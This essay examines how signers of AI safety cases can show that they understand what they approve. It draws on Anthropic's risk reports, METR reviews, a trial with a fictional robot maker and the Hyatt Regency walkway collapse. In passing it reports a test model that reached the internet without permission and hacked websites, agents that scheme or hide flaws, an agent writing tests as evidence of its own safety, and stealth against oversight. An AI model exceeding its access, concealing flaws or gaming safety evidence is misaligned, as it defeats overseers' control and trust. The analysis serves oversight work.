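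Several groups could have known about the gap. The engineers who created the setting presumably knew what it did, and someone must have applied it to the feedback platforms. The vendors knew how they screened people. Contractors hired for red-teaming may have noticed that nothing they typed was ever blocked, though they could easily have assumed this was the point of their job. The team that watched for misuse would have had trouble noticing, because without logs an unprotected platform looks the same as one that nobody is misusing.

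An outsider could not have found the gap by reading the February report carefully, just as a careful reader of the Nimrod safety case could not have discovered that the fire suppression system did not exist. METR's reviews that spring dealt with sabotage and automated research in any case. Anthropic might have found the gap by listing every route through which a person can reach a model and checking which ones bypass the filters. Drawing an STPA control structure requires much the same work. An even simpler check would have been to use each route to send a request that the filters should block, and see whether they blocked it.

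The people who wrote the report therefore had a much better chance of closing the gap than its reviewers did. If the engineers did know, the failure was more like the Nimrod case than the 737 MAX case, because the missing knowledge already existed inside the organisation. Anthropic may have learned who knew what, but this is not in the public accounts.

Anthropic learned of another failure on the same platforms only from an outside tip. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to use models beyond their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. The flaw remained open for several weeks. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), describes a third case. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and three times it hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted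 it to search its old records.

These cases weaken any argument that begins "we have not found any concerning incidents". METR had already advised Anthropic in 2025 to put more effort into gathering and documenting incidents if it wanted such arguments to convince people.

The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards, so it would be unfair to conclude that Anthropic's are worse. Mowshowitz became moderately more positive about Anthropic because it disclosed so much that it did not have to. A public correction of an earlier safety document is rare in any industry, and it gives the next signer a record of the error, which BAE Systems' customers never got.

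### Reviews of the August report

Anthropic also raised its rating for harm from misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions, from very low to low. It thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. Unlike with the Nimrod, someone with authority had evidently looked at a tidy argument and decided not to rely on it fully.

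Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a review of this assessment by Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's models, which spent 24 minutes on it with access to internal messages, documents and code. Claude found the assessment largely faithful but more reassuring in one place than the full record supported, and thought Anthropic should have published an outline of an incident it had redacted completely.

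METR's access varied between reviews. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but redacted nothing.

METR had extensive private data when it reviewed the section on automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published the review alongside a broader study, the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted from that study most of the evidence METR had found most informative,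 on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Better access for the reviewer can therefore leave the public with less information to judge by. METR probably understood Anthropic's research in November 2026 far better than the reviewers of DeepMind's paper understood Gemini. But like Elgin's physician, METR's readers have good reason to trust a conclusion they could not explain.

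### Who has to approve a report

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, gives the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether any development or release that depends on it can go ahead. The Responsible Scaling Officer is the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. The Long-Term Benefit Trust in the table helps to oversee the company alongside its board.

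| Who | What they receive | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The report, internal criticism of it, and any outside comments available | Approve or reject it |
| Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | The approved report, the decision and the internal criticism | Approve or reject it only if the case depends heavily on competitors' models being risky anyway; the Trust can also request an outside review |
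| At least 200 employees | The final report, unredacted | Report suspected breaches of the policy, anonymously if they wish |
| Outside reviewers, when there are any | The report, with only the redactions that the law makes necessary | Publish their criticism, without confidential details |

The rule about employees is a strength. Anyone who wanted to see the whole Nimrod safety case had to use one computer in Chadderton, whereas an Anthropic engineer who could tell that a paragraph is wrong has a reasonable chance of seeing it. But the engineer has to read that paragraph in a 186-page report and realise that something is missing from it. People are better at spotting false statements about their own work than at noticing that a report omits it.

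Outside review is compulsory only when a risk report meets two conditions. The report must cover a model that, in Anthropic's judgement, can automate AI research or has dramatically accelerated it, and the public version must omit so much that a reasonable safety researcher could not tell whether to agree with it. A problem with the biological filters, however serious, would not trigger a review under this rule. METR's doubts about the early warning threshold show that informed people can disagree about how close a model is to such a threshold, yet Anthropic, the company that would face the review, decides whether its own model meets the first condition.

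The Trust can fill some of this gap. In April 2026, Anthropic gave it the power to request reviews and a say over who carries them out. It had not used that power for the August report, and Mowshowitz thinks it should next time.

The timing of the reviews is another weakness. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have normally made their decision. Anthropic says it wants to move towards finishing outside reviews before the board and the Trust see the report, and may require this later. METR's two reviews of the August report appeared about ten and twelve weeks after the report.

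The policy makes it very clear who is answerable, so that half of the tracing condition should be easy to meet, but it does much less to ensure that those people understand the system. ONR expects the owner of a nuclear safety case to understand its assumptions and the limits that follow from them. Anthropic's approval rules do not require the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer to show comparable understanding. Both may understand the models very well. But if they approved a report they did not understand, the review that the company commissions roughly once a year would find nothing wrong, because it checks whether the company has followed its own procedures.

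Other developers divide the decision in broadly similar ways. Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, a staff group called the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the chief executive or someone they designate decides and accepts any remaining risk, and the board can reverse the decision. Under Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework, a corporate governance body judges whether a safety case is adequate, but the framework doesn't name the body's members. Outsiders can therefore tell who is answerable more easily at OpenAI and Anthropic than at Google DeepMind.

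Legislators have mostly placed duties on companies rather than on the people who sign risk reports. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, and prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The EU's code of practice of July 2025, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for them to allocate responsibility for managing and overseeing the most serious risks. New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 and before later amendments, required developers to designate senior staff to ensure compliance. None of these texts requires individuals to show that they understand a model before approving its release. Anthropic addresses laws such as SB 53 in separate documents, so the approval of its risk reports by two named officers remains a commitment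 under a voluntary policy that its board can change.

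## A trial of testing the decision-maker's own understanding

Anthropic's policy names the two people who approve its risk reports, but does not require them to show that they understand what they approve. Bloomfield argues that safety cases were originally meant to demonstrate understanding, and that they are losing this role. Teams work faster, reviewers look less closely, experienced engineers retire, and software can now generate much of the paperwork. A safety case can therefore look good even if nobody who relies on it understands the system.

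In April 2026 Bloomfield proposed two further documents. The Understanding Basis is an argument that the available understanding is enough for a particular decision. In the Personal Understanding Statement, the decision-maker sets out what they do and do not understand. Barrett and colleagues, including Bloomfield, worked out both documents in detail, tried them on a fictional company, and published the results in August.

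### The Understanding Basis

To write an Understanding Basis, the experts start from the safety case and add an argument that it gives people enough understanding to decide. They have to show four things:

- The argument holds together and survives serious attempts to refute it.
- Evidence from the real world supports it, which Bloomfield calls tethering.
- It agrees with what people in related fields know, or the experts can explain why it differs.
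- Its simplifications are true enough for the decision.

The Nimrod safety case shows why tethering matters. Its statements about the hot-air duct were consistent with one another, but not with the aircraft.

In the trial, comparing the safety case with another field was especially productive. The team looked at guidance from Britain's National Protective Security Authority on insiders, meaning employees who misuse their access, and realised that the safety case did not consider whether an AI agent might manipulate employees or help an outside attacker get in. Someone checking only the logic of the case would probably have missed both dangers, because the case mentioned neither. Making such a comparison takes little effort and brings in knowledge that none of the contributors has. However, the team ran out of time to act on what it found.

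Elgin calls a useful simplification a felicitous falsehood, meaning a description that people know to be inaccurate but that helps them understand because of what it leaves out. For example, engineers routinely treat solid objects as perfectly rigid, although every object bends a little. An ordinary assumption, by contrast, may turn out to be true.

Suppose a robot arm one metre long bends by 2 mm at the tip when it lifts its heaviest load. An engineer calculating how close the arm will come to a worker treats it as rigid and allows a 10 mm margin for errors in position. This makes the arm's path much easier to work out, and the 2 mm error is well within the margin. But the bend in a simple beam fixed at one end grows with the cube of its length. If the company doubles the length of the arm and changes nothing else, the tip will bend by 2 × 2³ = 16 mm, and the arm could come closer to the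 worker than the calculation allows.

The engineer can treat the arm as rigid because they know how large the error is and when the simplification stops being good enough. Barrett and colleagues examined four simplifications from Google DeepMind's safety case and found that none met this standard. One treated an AI's ability to act stealthily as equivalent to a human's, but nobody knows how large the error is. The team recorded three of the four as reasons to doubt the case and had already replaced the fourth.

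They were more lenient in a second exercise, on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI built with current techniques would cause human extinction. They accepted as a felicitous falsehood the idea that people should model AI trained by reinforcement learning as seeking power. This assumption may be sensible for planning, but nobody can measure how far it departs from the truth for a system that does not exist yet, so a decision-maker can rely on it much less than on the rigid arm.

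### What the signer has to show

In the Personal Understanding Statement, the signer claims to understand enough to make the decision and supports the claim with evidence. They have to understand four objects:

- the safety justification, meaning the argument and evidence that the system is safe enough
- the system in its context, including the people and equipment around it
- the decision, including what it is for and what would follow if it were wrong
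- the choice of frame, meaning why they are making this decision and not a different one.

A signer could understand the first three perfectly and still be answering the wrong question. A company that wants to write software faster could train its programmers better instead of buying an AI agent, but studying the agent would not reveal that option. Barrett and colleagues therefore treat the choice of frame as a test the signer must pass before the rest counts.

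For each object, the signer demonstrates five capabilities. The team designed tests for them, including these:

| Capability | Example of a test |
|---|---|
| Reason | With the safety case closed, work out how the AI agent could cause harm from a description of the system |
| Explain | Explain the system to a colleague without notes, then answer questions for 15 minutes |
| Predict | Say how the risks would change if, for example, the company halved its capacity to oversee the agent |
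| Challenge | Find two or three errors that an expert has planted in a plausible analysis |
| Revise | State what evidence would reverse the recommendation |

Bloomfield calls such obstacles "designed friction". They make it harder to approve a document just because it reads well. Michael Teal, who approved MCAS at Boeing, would have learned a lot from having to predict what the software would do after one false sensor reading.

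No signer can do all this for every part of a large system, so the statement allows two ways of claiming to understand a part. Direct grasp means the signer can reconstruct and defend it personally. Warranted deference means the signer relies on someone else's grasp, but knows the part's role in the whole and has good reason to trust that person. The signer must record which they are claiming and, if they are deferring, why.

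A director may be unable to check the circuit that cuts power when a robot arm moves too fast. Deferring to experts is still warranted if the director knows that the circuit is the last protection against faulty software, that an outside laboratory tested it on the current model, and which claims would fail if the laboratory were wrong. Trusting the circuit because the engineers sounded confident is not warranted, and the people who signed off the Nimrod safety case after a presentation were in much the same position as a director who does that.

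Deference also requires somebody who knows the answer. The team noted that deference could not make up for the gap in understanding of one safeguard in the trial, because no established practice existed. In a large company, a chief executive may defer to a technical director, who defers to a head of research, who defers to the safety engineers. Barrett and colleagues leave open how the chief executive could show that their trust is justified.

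The signer also keeps a register of what they do not fully understand. For each item, they record how much they understand and whether the decision depends on it. Gaps that do not affect the decision are harmless, but for any other gap the signer has to close it, find good grounds to defer to someone else, or not make the decision. This rule is sensible because nobody understands everything, and a signer who claims to should probably not be believed.

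Signers also record any unease, even if they can't yet say what is wrong. One participant was wary because the argument seemed so complete, and worried that good arguments can make people feel they understand something before they do.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

Psychologists have studied this feeling since 2002, when Rozenblit and Keil published experiments on what they called the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood 48 things, such as how a zip or a can opener works. They wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Then they rated their understanding again, and their ratings fell. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film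 plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

Later researchers have found the illusion again, including in people with power. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees*, ran three preregistered studies with 607 people in total. Self-ratings for devices fell in all three, typically by a quarter to half a point on the seven-point scale. In the first study, ratings fell by 0.51 points among people who had imagined choosing a flatmate, which made them feel powerful, and by 0.20 among people who had imagined needing a room. But power had no clear effect in the other two studies, so there is little reason to think that being in charge makes the illusion much worse.

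Expertise does not reliably protect people from overestimating their understanding. *The Curse of Expertise* (2016) reports that people with more education accurately judged their general ability to explain things, but overestimated it for topics close to what they had studied. A director who trained as a software engineer may therefore be overconfident about the software. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* argues that people also confuse knowing what a device does with knowing how its parts do it. Someone who has often heard that "the code checks stop harmful changes" could easily feel that they know how the checks work.

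These are good reasons to test signers, but they do not show that any particular signer is mistaken. The drops in confidence are modest, and a manager who has spent months on a project differs from a student thinking about a zip. In the second of Körner and colleagues' three studies, independent judges rated people's explanations slightly higher than the people had first rated themselves. A loss of confidence therefore does not prove ignorance, and a company should look at what signers can explain as well as how sure they feel.

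Discovering a gap in their understanding may not change what people decide. Earlier researchers had reported that people took more moderate political positions after trying to explain how a policy would work. *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* describes three failed attempts to replicate this, with 1,054 participants in total. Politics is a special case, but a signer who fails a test might also feel humbler and sign anyway, so a company would be wise to agree beforehand what happens after a failed test.

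AI-written safety documents could make this worse. Bloomfield worries that a language model will produce arguments with plausible errors that reviewers struggle to find, or consistent arguments that no longer match how people operate the system. Reviewers who receive a finished argument may also skip the discussion that would have helped them understand it. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that people may believe they know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI. Barrett and colleagues point out that an AI agent could even write tests that later count as evidence of its own safety, so in their trial nothing the agent wrote counts until someone has independently confirmed it. Bloomfield has worked on a tool that assembles safety cases from reusable theories and does not oppose automation, but wants people to judge such tools by their effect on understanding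 as well as their speed, because the danger is that automation "merely industrializes persuasive paperwork". One proposed check is to take away the automated help and see whether the reviewer can still defend the argument.

### A robot maker and a coding agent

RobotCorp, the fictional company in the trial, makes robots that share a workspace with people, for instance in car factories. Its chief executive wants to write robot software faster by using a coding agent that runs on Gemini 2.5, the model in DeepMind's safety case. The company already has a safety case for code that people write, so the team had to examine what the agent would add.

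Four people with backgrounds in safety engineering, decision strategy, autonomous vehicles and philosophy took part for twelve weeks. They played both the experts who write the Understanding Basis and the person who makes the decision. Two researchers, the team leader and Bloomfield, supported them.

They hoped to reuse DeepMind's safety case, much as a carmaker uses a supplier's safety documents for a component. Its unresolved faults were one obstacle, but it would have been a poor fit even without them:

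| | DeepMind's safety case | What RobotCorp needed |
|---|---|---|
| Where people use the model | Inside Google | Inside a customer's company |
| Oversight | Google's own | Whatever RobotCorp could build |
| Unacceptable harm | More than $1 billion in losses, on the reviewers' reading | More than $10 million in losses, any death, or more than one casualty |
| Causes | Scheming | Scheming and ordinary mistakes |

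The most important difference is in oversight. DeepMind presented its argument as one about what the model could not do, but part of it was that Google's oversight would stop a model without exceptional stealth, and a customer doesn't get that oversight with the model. Barrett and colleagues want AI developers to tell customers under what conditions a safety claim holds, how the model is known to fail, and which version the test results apply to. Suppliers of safety-critical parts for cars and railways already provide this kind of information.

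The team had planned to let the whole company use Gemini, but it then narrowed the plan to a coding agent for the product developers. It also added protections that would work even if the agent were a better programmer than anyone checking its work. Physical limits on the robots would hold whatever the software did. Before any of the agent's code went into a product, the company would check that each change matched an approved requirement, run several tools with different blind spots, and review the agent's changes together in case it had spread something harmful across them. For changes that affected safety, two people would review the code without first reading the agent's explanation.

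RobotCorp had built none of these protections, so there was no evidence that they worked. The team therefore narrowed the decision again. The head of product development would decide whether to keep paying for the safeguards and the evidence, instead of the chief executive deciding whether to deploy the agent. Deployment would be a separate decision later.

Barrett and colleagues regard their main finding as being that trying to justify their understanding changed both the design and the decision. Making the smaller decision was certainly more honest than going ahead with a deployment nobody could defend. It is less clear how much the method contributed, because Barrett and Bloomfield had both helped to review DeepMind's case, so they already knew many of its faults, and a good team using STPA might have added similar protections.

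Making the decision smaller can also become a habit. One participant feared "a long (infinite?) iteration of similar decisions" if nobody ever finds a reliable way to test AI tools. A company could approve several rounds of investment, each reasonable by itself, and then feel it had spent too much to refuse deployment.

### One gap in the register

One participant filled in this row about the system:

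| What the signer does not grasp | How much they grasp | Does the decision depend on it? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether audits and recalls would work at scale for faulty code in robots already sold | Partially | No for investment, yes for deployment | Accept the gap for now; it is enough to know that the safety case openly leaves this risk in place |

Suppose RobotCorp has deployed the agent, and after two months someone catches it hiding a flaw. The company suspends the agent at once, but the agent's code is already running in, say, 900 robots at 40 factories. The company has to trace every change the agent made, audit each version of the software it has shipped, and recall robots if an audit fails. In the meantime, the workers depend on the physical limits. The participant understood this plan but did not know whether it would work with so many robots.

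The gap in the signer's knowledge cannot hurt anybody if the decision is only about investment, because no robot contains the agent's code. But a worker's life could depend on the answer if the decision is about deployment. The same knowledge is therefore enough for the investment decision but not for the deployment decision. This distinction is the register's most useful feature, and it is why a company should never reuse an old statement for a new decision without going through every row again.

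Even so, "no for investment" is a little too generous. If recalls could never work at this scale, RobotCorp might never be able to justify deployment, and the money would be wasted. The head of product development should have some reason to think a recall could work, but does not need to know that it would.

The participants recorded ten gaps in all, and marked six as unresolved gaps that the decision depended on. For example, they did not know what it would cost to delay deployment, although the point of investing was to gain something by deploying. Under the method's rule, the head of product development was not ready to approve even the smaller decision.

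Another of the six was the target in the safety case, a chance of less than 1 in 10,000 that the agent would cause unacceptable harm over three months. The participant recorded no grasp at all of where this number came from, which is unsurprising because nobody had derived it. The team divided it between human malice, the agent's mistakes and the agent's scheming:

1/20,000 + 1/40,000 + 1/40,000 = 1/10,000

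The draft then allows the full 1 in 40,000 for scheming that does harm through the robots' code. But a scheming agent could also do harm by interfering with the company's systems, such as its finances. Unless that risk is zero, the total exceeds the target. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they had not yet divided up the allowance for scheming, and the case was only a draft. Still, a signer should be able to find this kind of problem by reasoning through the argument, which here requires only addition.

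### Tests that nobody has taken

The team designed 33 tests, covering every combination of object and capability except one, but nobody took any of them. The trial therefore shows that people can write such tests, but not whether the tests distinguish signers who understand a system from those who don't.

No participant tried to understand the whole either. Each of the four wrote about one object, but a single person has to meet the tracing condition. All four had also helped with the analysis, unlike most real signers. Writing the statements still made them admit to gaps, which is encouraging, but a head of product development who had only read the documents would probably have found more gaps.

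RobotCorp is fictional, so nobody had a deadline, a budget or a career at stake. A real chief executive may refuse to sit a test, and the engineer who marks it may be reluctant to fail their employer. The proposed marking does not always solve this problem, because signers would mark some of the tests themselves, including one that asks how they would react if the experts they relied on turned out not to understand a risk. The illusion of explanatory depth is a strong argument against self-marking.

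Pass marks also need to account for guessing. On the test of hidden changes to the system, the signer must get at least five out of six right or give good reasoning. If the signer only had to say whether each change weakened the case, someone who guessed would pass about 11% of the time (7 in 64). Requiring written reasons would make it much harder to pass by guessing.

A deeper problem is that many of the tests mark answers against the safety case. They can show that someone has mastered the document, but they cannot correct an error that the signer and the examiner share. A Nimrod signer could have passed by explaining that the duct was hot only while engines were starting. At Boeing, the expert would have accepted four seconds as the correct pilot response time.

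One of the 33 tests avoids this by having the signer write down, before each red-team result arrives, what they expect and how confident they are. The result then shows whether the signer was right, regardless of what the safety case predicted. A company that already uses red teams could try this on its next project, and it would take the signer a few minutes per result. A signer who was often surprised would have good reason to ask more questions before approving anything.

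## Whether a signer who relies on others can be responsible

In Missouri, a licensed engineer's personal seal on structural plans has the legal force of a signature. On 17 July 1981, two walkways in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City fell into a crowded lobby, killing 114 people and injuring at least 186. Jack Gillum, president of the firm that did the structural engineering, had sealed the plans. He had left the walkways to an employee, Daniel Duncan, who meant to have a steel company design their most important connections. The company thought Duncan had already designed them.

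Gillum's defence was that he had relied on other qualified people, as engineers customarily do, and most people who sign safety cases could make the same defence.

### A connection that nobody designed

In *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988), the Missouri Court of Appeals describes how this happened. The fourth-floor walkway hung directly above the second-floor one. In the original design, six steel rods ran from the ceiling down through both walkways, and each walkway rested on the rods at its own connections. The steel company, Havens, had trouble fabricating this and proposed two sets of rods, one from the ceiling to the fourth-floor walkway and another from there down to the second-floor one. With this change, the fourth-floor connections had to carry both walkways instead of only the fourth-floor one.

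As first drawn, the connections had only 60% of the capacity that the city's building code required, and doubling the load left them with 31%. If one connection failed, the whole walkway would fall.

A steel company can design such connections if the structural engineer asks it to. Duncan intended Havens to do this, but his drawings looked finished and left out load figures Havens would have needed, so Havens followed the drawings. Kelly warned of the same danger in large safety cases, where each team assumes another is dealing with a problem.

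Several checks could have exposed the mistake. The firm's procedures required a detailed check of special connections when Havens sent back its own drawings, but nobody did one for the walkways. When a technician asked Duncan about the change in the rods, he replied that it was "basically the same as the one rod concept". He also assured an architect that the new arrangement was safe, without doing the necessary calculations.

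Then the atrium roof collapsed during construction because of poor workmanship, and the owner paid Gillum's firm to check the design of the entire atrium. Gillum promised that he "would personally look at every connection in the hotel". The firm checked only the roof steel but reported that the walkways were satisfactory. They fell about a year after the hotel was complete.

### What the court decided

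Missouri's licensing board revoked both men's licences and the firm's certificate, and all three appealed. Gillum had testified that he had no authority over Havens's employees and so could not accept responsibility for their drawings.

The court rejected this. Under Missouri law, an engineer who seals any of the plans is responsible for the whole engineering project, unless they add a signed statement that specifies which documents the seal covers and disclaims responsibility for the rest. Gillum had not added one. The court held that he could not delegate the duty, and that a custom of relying on steel companies could not override the law.

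Under this rule, an engineer who had checked Duncan's work very carefully would still have been responsible for Duncan's mistakes. Gillum's case was easier because the court also upheld a finding that he was grossly negligent himself. He had sealed a crucial drawing without reviewing it or making sure that someone else had. According to Structure magazine, the court focused more on Gillum's failings as a manager than as an engineer. He could leave the calculations to others, as long as he made sure they were done.

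The ruling concerned licences, which exist to protect the public, and the court wrote that the engineers would have been subject to discipline even if the walkways had never fallen. The court did not decide whether a seal makes an engineer liable to the victims. *Section 13 Alternate Theories of Liability*, a guide to Missouri law, notes that people suing designers widely cite the case to argue that a seal alone creates a duty to victims.

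The conduct committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers thought Gillum's seal made him responsible for every element of the structural design and recommended expelling him (ASCE, 2007). The society's board found him "vicariously responsible", meaning answerable for someone else's conduct, but not grossly negligent, and suspended him for three years. Both bodies held him responsible because of his position, but they disagreed about his personal fault.

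### Four answers

There are four plausible answers to the signature question, and each would have asked something different of Gillum:

| Answer | What it would have required |
|---|---|
| The signer must grasp the whole directly | Gillum works through the loads on the walkway connections himself |
| Warranted deference is enough | Gillum knows what depends on the connections and has good reason to believe that Duncan worked out the loads |
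| The organisation understands, and the signer speaks for it | The firm as a whole understands the walkways, and Gillum reports its conclusion |
| The signature creates liability and a duty to understand | Gillum has to find out whether the walkways are safe and answer for the result, but his seal is no evidence that he has found out |

### Grasping the whole directly

The best argument for requiring signers to understand the whole design themselves is that dangers often come from how the parts fit together. Someone who examined the complete walkway design would have had a good chance of noticing that one walkway now hung from the other. Engineers reviewing such a connection normally assemble its pieces on paper or in their heads, but Duncan did not. A walkway is simple enough for one competent person to understand, and so is much of the engineering that people sign for.

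Large systems are different. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) describes a particle physics experiment whose paper had 99 authors. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. Five groups then measured 300,000 events to find the 47 that mattered. Many of the authors would not have known how the team got a given number in the paper. A few people who knew the data best wrote the first draft, but Hardwig warns against assuming that even they completely understood the experiment.

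The philosopher Hardwig argues that a person who insisted on checking everything themselves would end up with beliefs that were "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested". Similarly, a director who personally rechecked every calculation in a reactor's safety case would check most of them badly and have less time to ask whether two safety systems shared a power supply.

Refusing to run any system that no single person can grasp is a consistent position, but it would rule out airliners and hospitals as well as advanced AI.

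### Relying on people who know

Hardwig gives the best argument that deference can be enough. If an expert has good evidence for a claim, and a layperson has good reason to believe that the expert does, then the layperson is rational to believe the claim too, even if they could never understand the evidence. Otherwise, most of what people believe in a complex society would be irrational, and increasingly so as the society's knowledge grew.

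He adds the condition that a chain of trust must end with someone who has the evidence. The chain behind Gillum's seal did not, because Gillum trusted Duncan, Duncan says he trusted Havens, and Havens trusted the drawings that carried Gillum's seal. Gillum could have discovered this by asking to see the calculations. Duncan testified that he had made one of them, but the firm's files, where it would normally have been, contained no record of it.

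Hardwig also accepts that a layperson can refuse to defer to an expert who has an interest in the outcome, will not admit a mistake, is protecting colleagues, or has given in to pressure. A signer can investigate all of these grounds without engineering knowledge. They matter more to a signer than to another engineer, who can test the argument directly. Before approving the release of an AI model, a chief executive could ask which of the people recommending release would suffer from a delay.

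One objection is that Hardwig wrote about belief and knowledge, and responsibility requires more. Elgin's physician may know that the patient has cancer and still be in no position to tell them. Barrett and colleagues answer much of this objection by treating warranted deference as a kind of understanding, because the signer has to know what the part does in the whole.

A harder objection is that a signer defers to each expert only on that expert's part of the system. Hardwig thinks laypeople may raise doubts but should let experts decide whether the doubts are sound, since experts know the subject better. This is good advice for a patient with a question about a drug, but a signer's worry may fall between two specialties. The monitoring expert can truthfully say that it is not a monitoring problem, and the testing expert that it is not a testing problem. A signer who follows Hardwig's advice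 will then drop the worry, even though neither expert was in a position to judge it.

### Speaking for the organisation

Hardwig also considers the possibility that no individual physicist knows the result of the experiment but the group does. On this view, a member should say "we know" instead of "I know". A company could likewise understand a system that none of its employees understands, and the signer would report what the company had concluded. The Office for Nuclear Regulation similarly treats the licensee as the body that must understand its plant. Barrett and colleagues also expect understanding to be spread across people and documents when a decision is critical enough to need very detailed arguments.

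Large scientific collaborations are a test of the idea because they also have to decide who stands behind a result. Habgood-Coote's *What's the Point of Authors?* discusses a 2015 paper on the Higgs boson's mass that listed 5,154 authors, many of whom had not read it. The philosophers Bryce Huebner, Rebecca Kukla and Eric Winsberg have argued that some research of this kind has no author.

Huebner and colleagues' argument depends on how a group divides its work. In the 1790s, the French engineer Gaspard de Prony employed people, including out-of-work hairdressers, to produce a huge set of mathematical tables using only addition and subtraction. None of them could have defended the tables, but Prony controlled the method, so he could vouch for the results, answer challenges and correct mistakes. Huebner and colleagues therefore call him the author.

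They contrast this with "radically collaborative" research, such as climate modelling or a drug trial across many hospitals. The specialists work in different institutions, and no one is in a position to bring all their work together. Kukla argues in *Author TBD* (2022) that such research in medicine is in an important sense "unauthored", and that this makes trust and accountability hard to secure.

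The distinction applies to safety cases. A signer in Prony's position can take responsibility for work by hundreds of people who each understand only a small piece. If the company works more the way climate models are built, with many teams making their own choices and nobody able to explain how the results fit together, the signer can announce the company's conclusion but cannot vouch for it. Unlike a scattered collaboration, a company has managers who can order teams to explain their assumptions to one another, though Boeing's managers did not use that power well enough.

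Habgood-Coote proposes replacing the title of author with several roles, including a spokesperson, who coordinates the response to criticism, and a guarantor, who gives their word that every claim in the paper is true. In radically collaborative research, there could be no guarantor, a group could fill the role, or the researchers could do more work until one of them could fill it. A physics journal can perhaps accept papers without a guarantor, but a company deciding whether to run a dangerous system should do the extra work, because people will treat the signature as a guarantee even if the signer means to act only as a spokesperson.

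The main objection to relying on the organisation is that nobody may end up responsible. Kasirzadeh, in *Scientific Collaboration and Collective Knowledge*, notes that treating a group as an author raises difficult questions about how the group relates to its members. Palermos (2022), in *Responsibility in epistemic collaborations*, lists several philosophers who deny that a collective can be responsible in itself. A person still has to notice the danger, even though a company can pay a fine and change its procedures.

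Writers mostly agree that the tracing condition requires a person, but they differ on how many. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) requires at least one human among those who design or operate the system. *Meaningful human control* (2021) first refers to one person, then to a "person or persons". *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) notes that the condition was meant for systems that involve many people, and treats it as met if some of them satisfy it.

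The plural is harmless if it means that several people each understand the system and accept responsibility for it. It would defeat the purpose if one person could understand the system while another accepted responsibility, as with the programmers and commanders in the weapons example. However, none of these versions requires the signer to be one of these people. A chief engineer who understands the system and accepts responsibility for it could meet the condition on behalf of a less knowledgeable director, but would need the power to stop the decision, which the worried engineers at Boeing did not have.

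### Liability and a duty to find out

The remaining answer, and the most modest, is that a signature makes someone answerable and obliges them to understand what they are signing, but does not show that they understand it. This fits Gillum's case, since nobody could have told from his seal whether he had studied the drawing for a week or never looked at it.

The wording of the tracing condition in *Human-controllable AI* (2025) allows a generous reading, on which a person need only be capable of understanding the system. A director who had not read the safety case would satisfy the condition on this reading. The duty to understand also closes this loophole, because a director who could have understood the case, had a duty to, and did not bother is clearly at fault. As with the drunk driver, responsibility can come from an earlier decision, in this case the decision not to ask.

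This justifies blame after an accident, but the tracing condition is also supposed to help prevent accidents. Gillum was fully responsible in law from the day he sealed the plans, but that didn't prevent the walkways from falling. Liability helps if it makes signers check more carefully before they sign. It may also lead them to hire lawyers to shift the liability to someone else, which often costs less than checking more carefully.

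Organisations therefore need evidence other than a signature that the signer understood the safety case. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025) discusses a similar problem with philosophy papers written with AI, where a name on the paper does not show that the person understood and endorsed the text. It proposes keeping the person's successive instructions to the AI, partly because limits they set before the AI wrote anything are evidence of what they understood. A signer's questions and objections about early drafts of a safety case would be useful for the same reason. They are harder to fake than a signature, and an auditor could check whether the answers changed anything.

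### Absorbing the blame

A serious objection to making signers liable is that they end up taking the blame for other people's failures. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a complex automated system, the human closest to an accident may absorb the blame despite having had little control over it, and so protect the technology and the company that made it. Tom Lawton and colleagues have warned that clinicians who use AI could similarly become "liability sinks". England's clinical safety officers, who approve software they did not build, face the same risk.

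Putting a person in the process does not solve this. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* points out that someone can be "in the loop" without understanding the system or being able to influence it.

Gillum made much the same complaint about Havens's employees when he testified that he could not accept responsibility "without authority and ability to direct them". The principle is right, but it was a poor defence because he had plenty of control. His firm had to approve Havens's drawings and could have rejected them. Duncan worked for him, and the owner had paid for a second look at the steel. He could also have disclaimed responsibility for the connections in writing, so that the owner would at least have known that somebody else had to take it.

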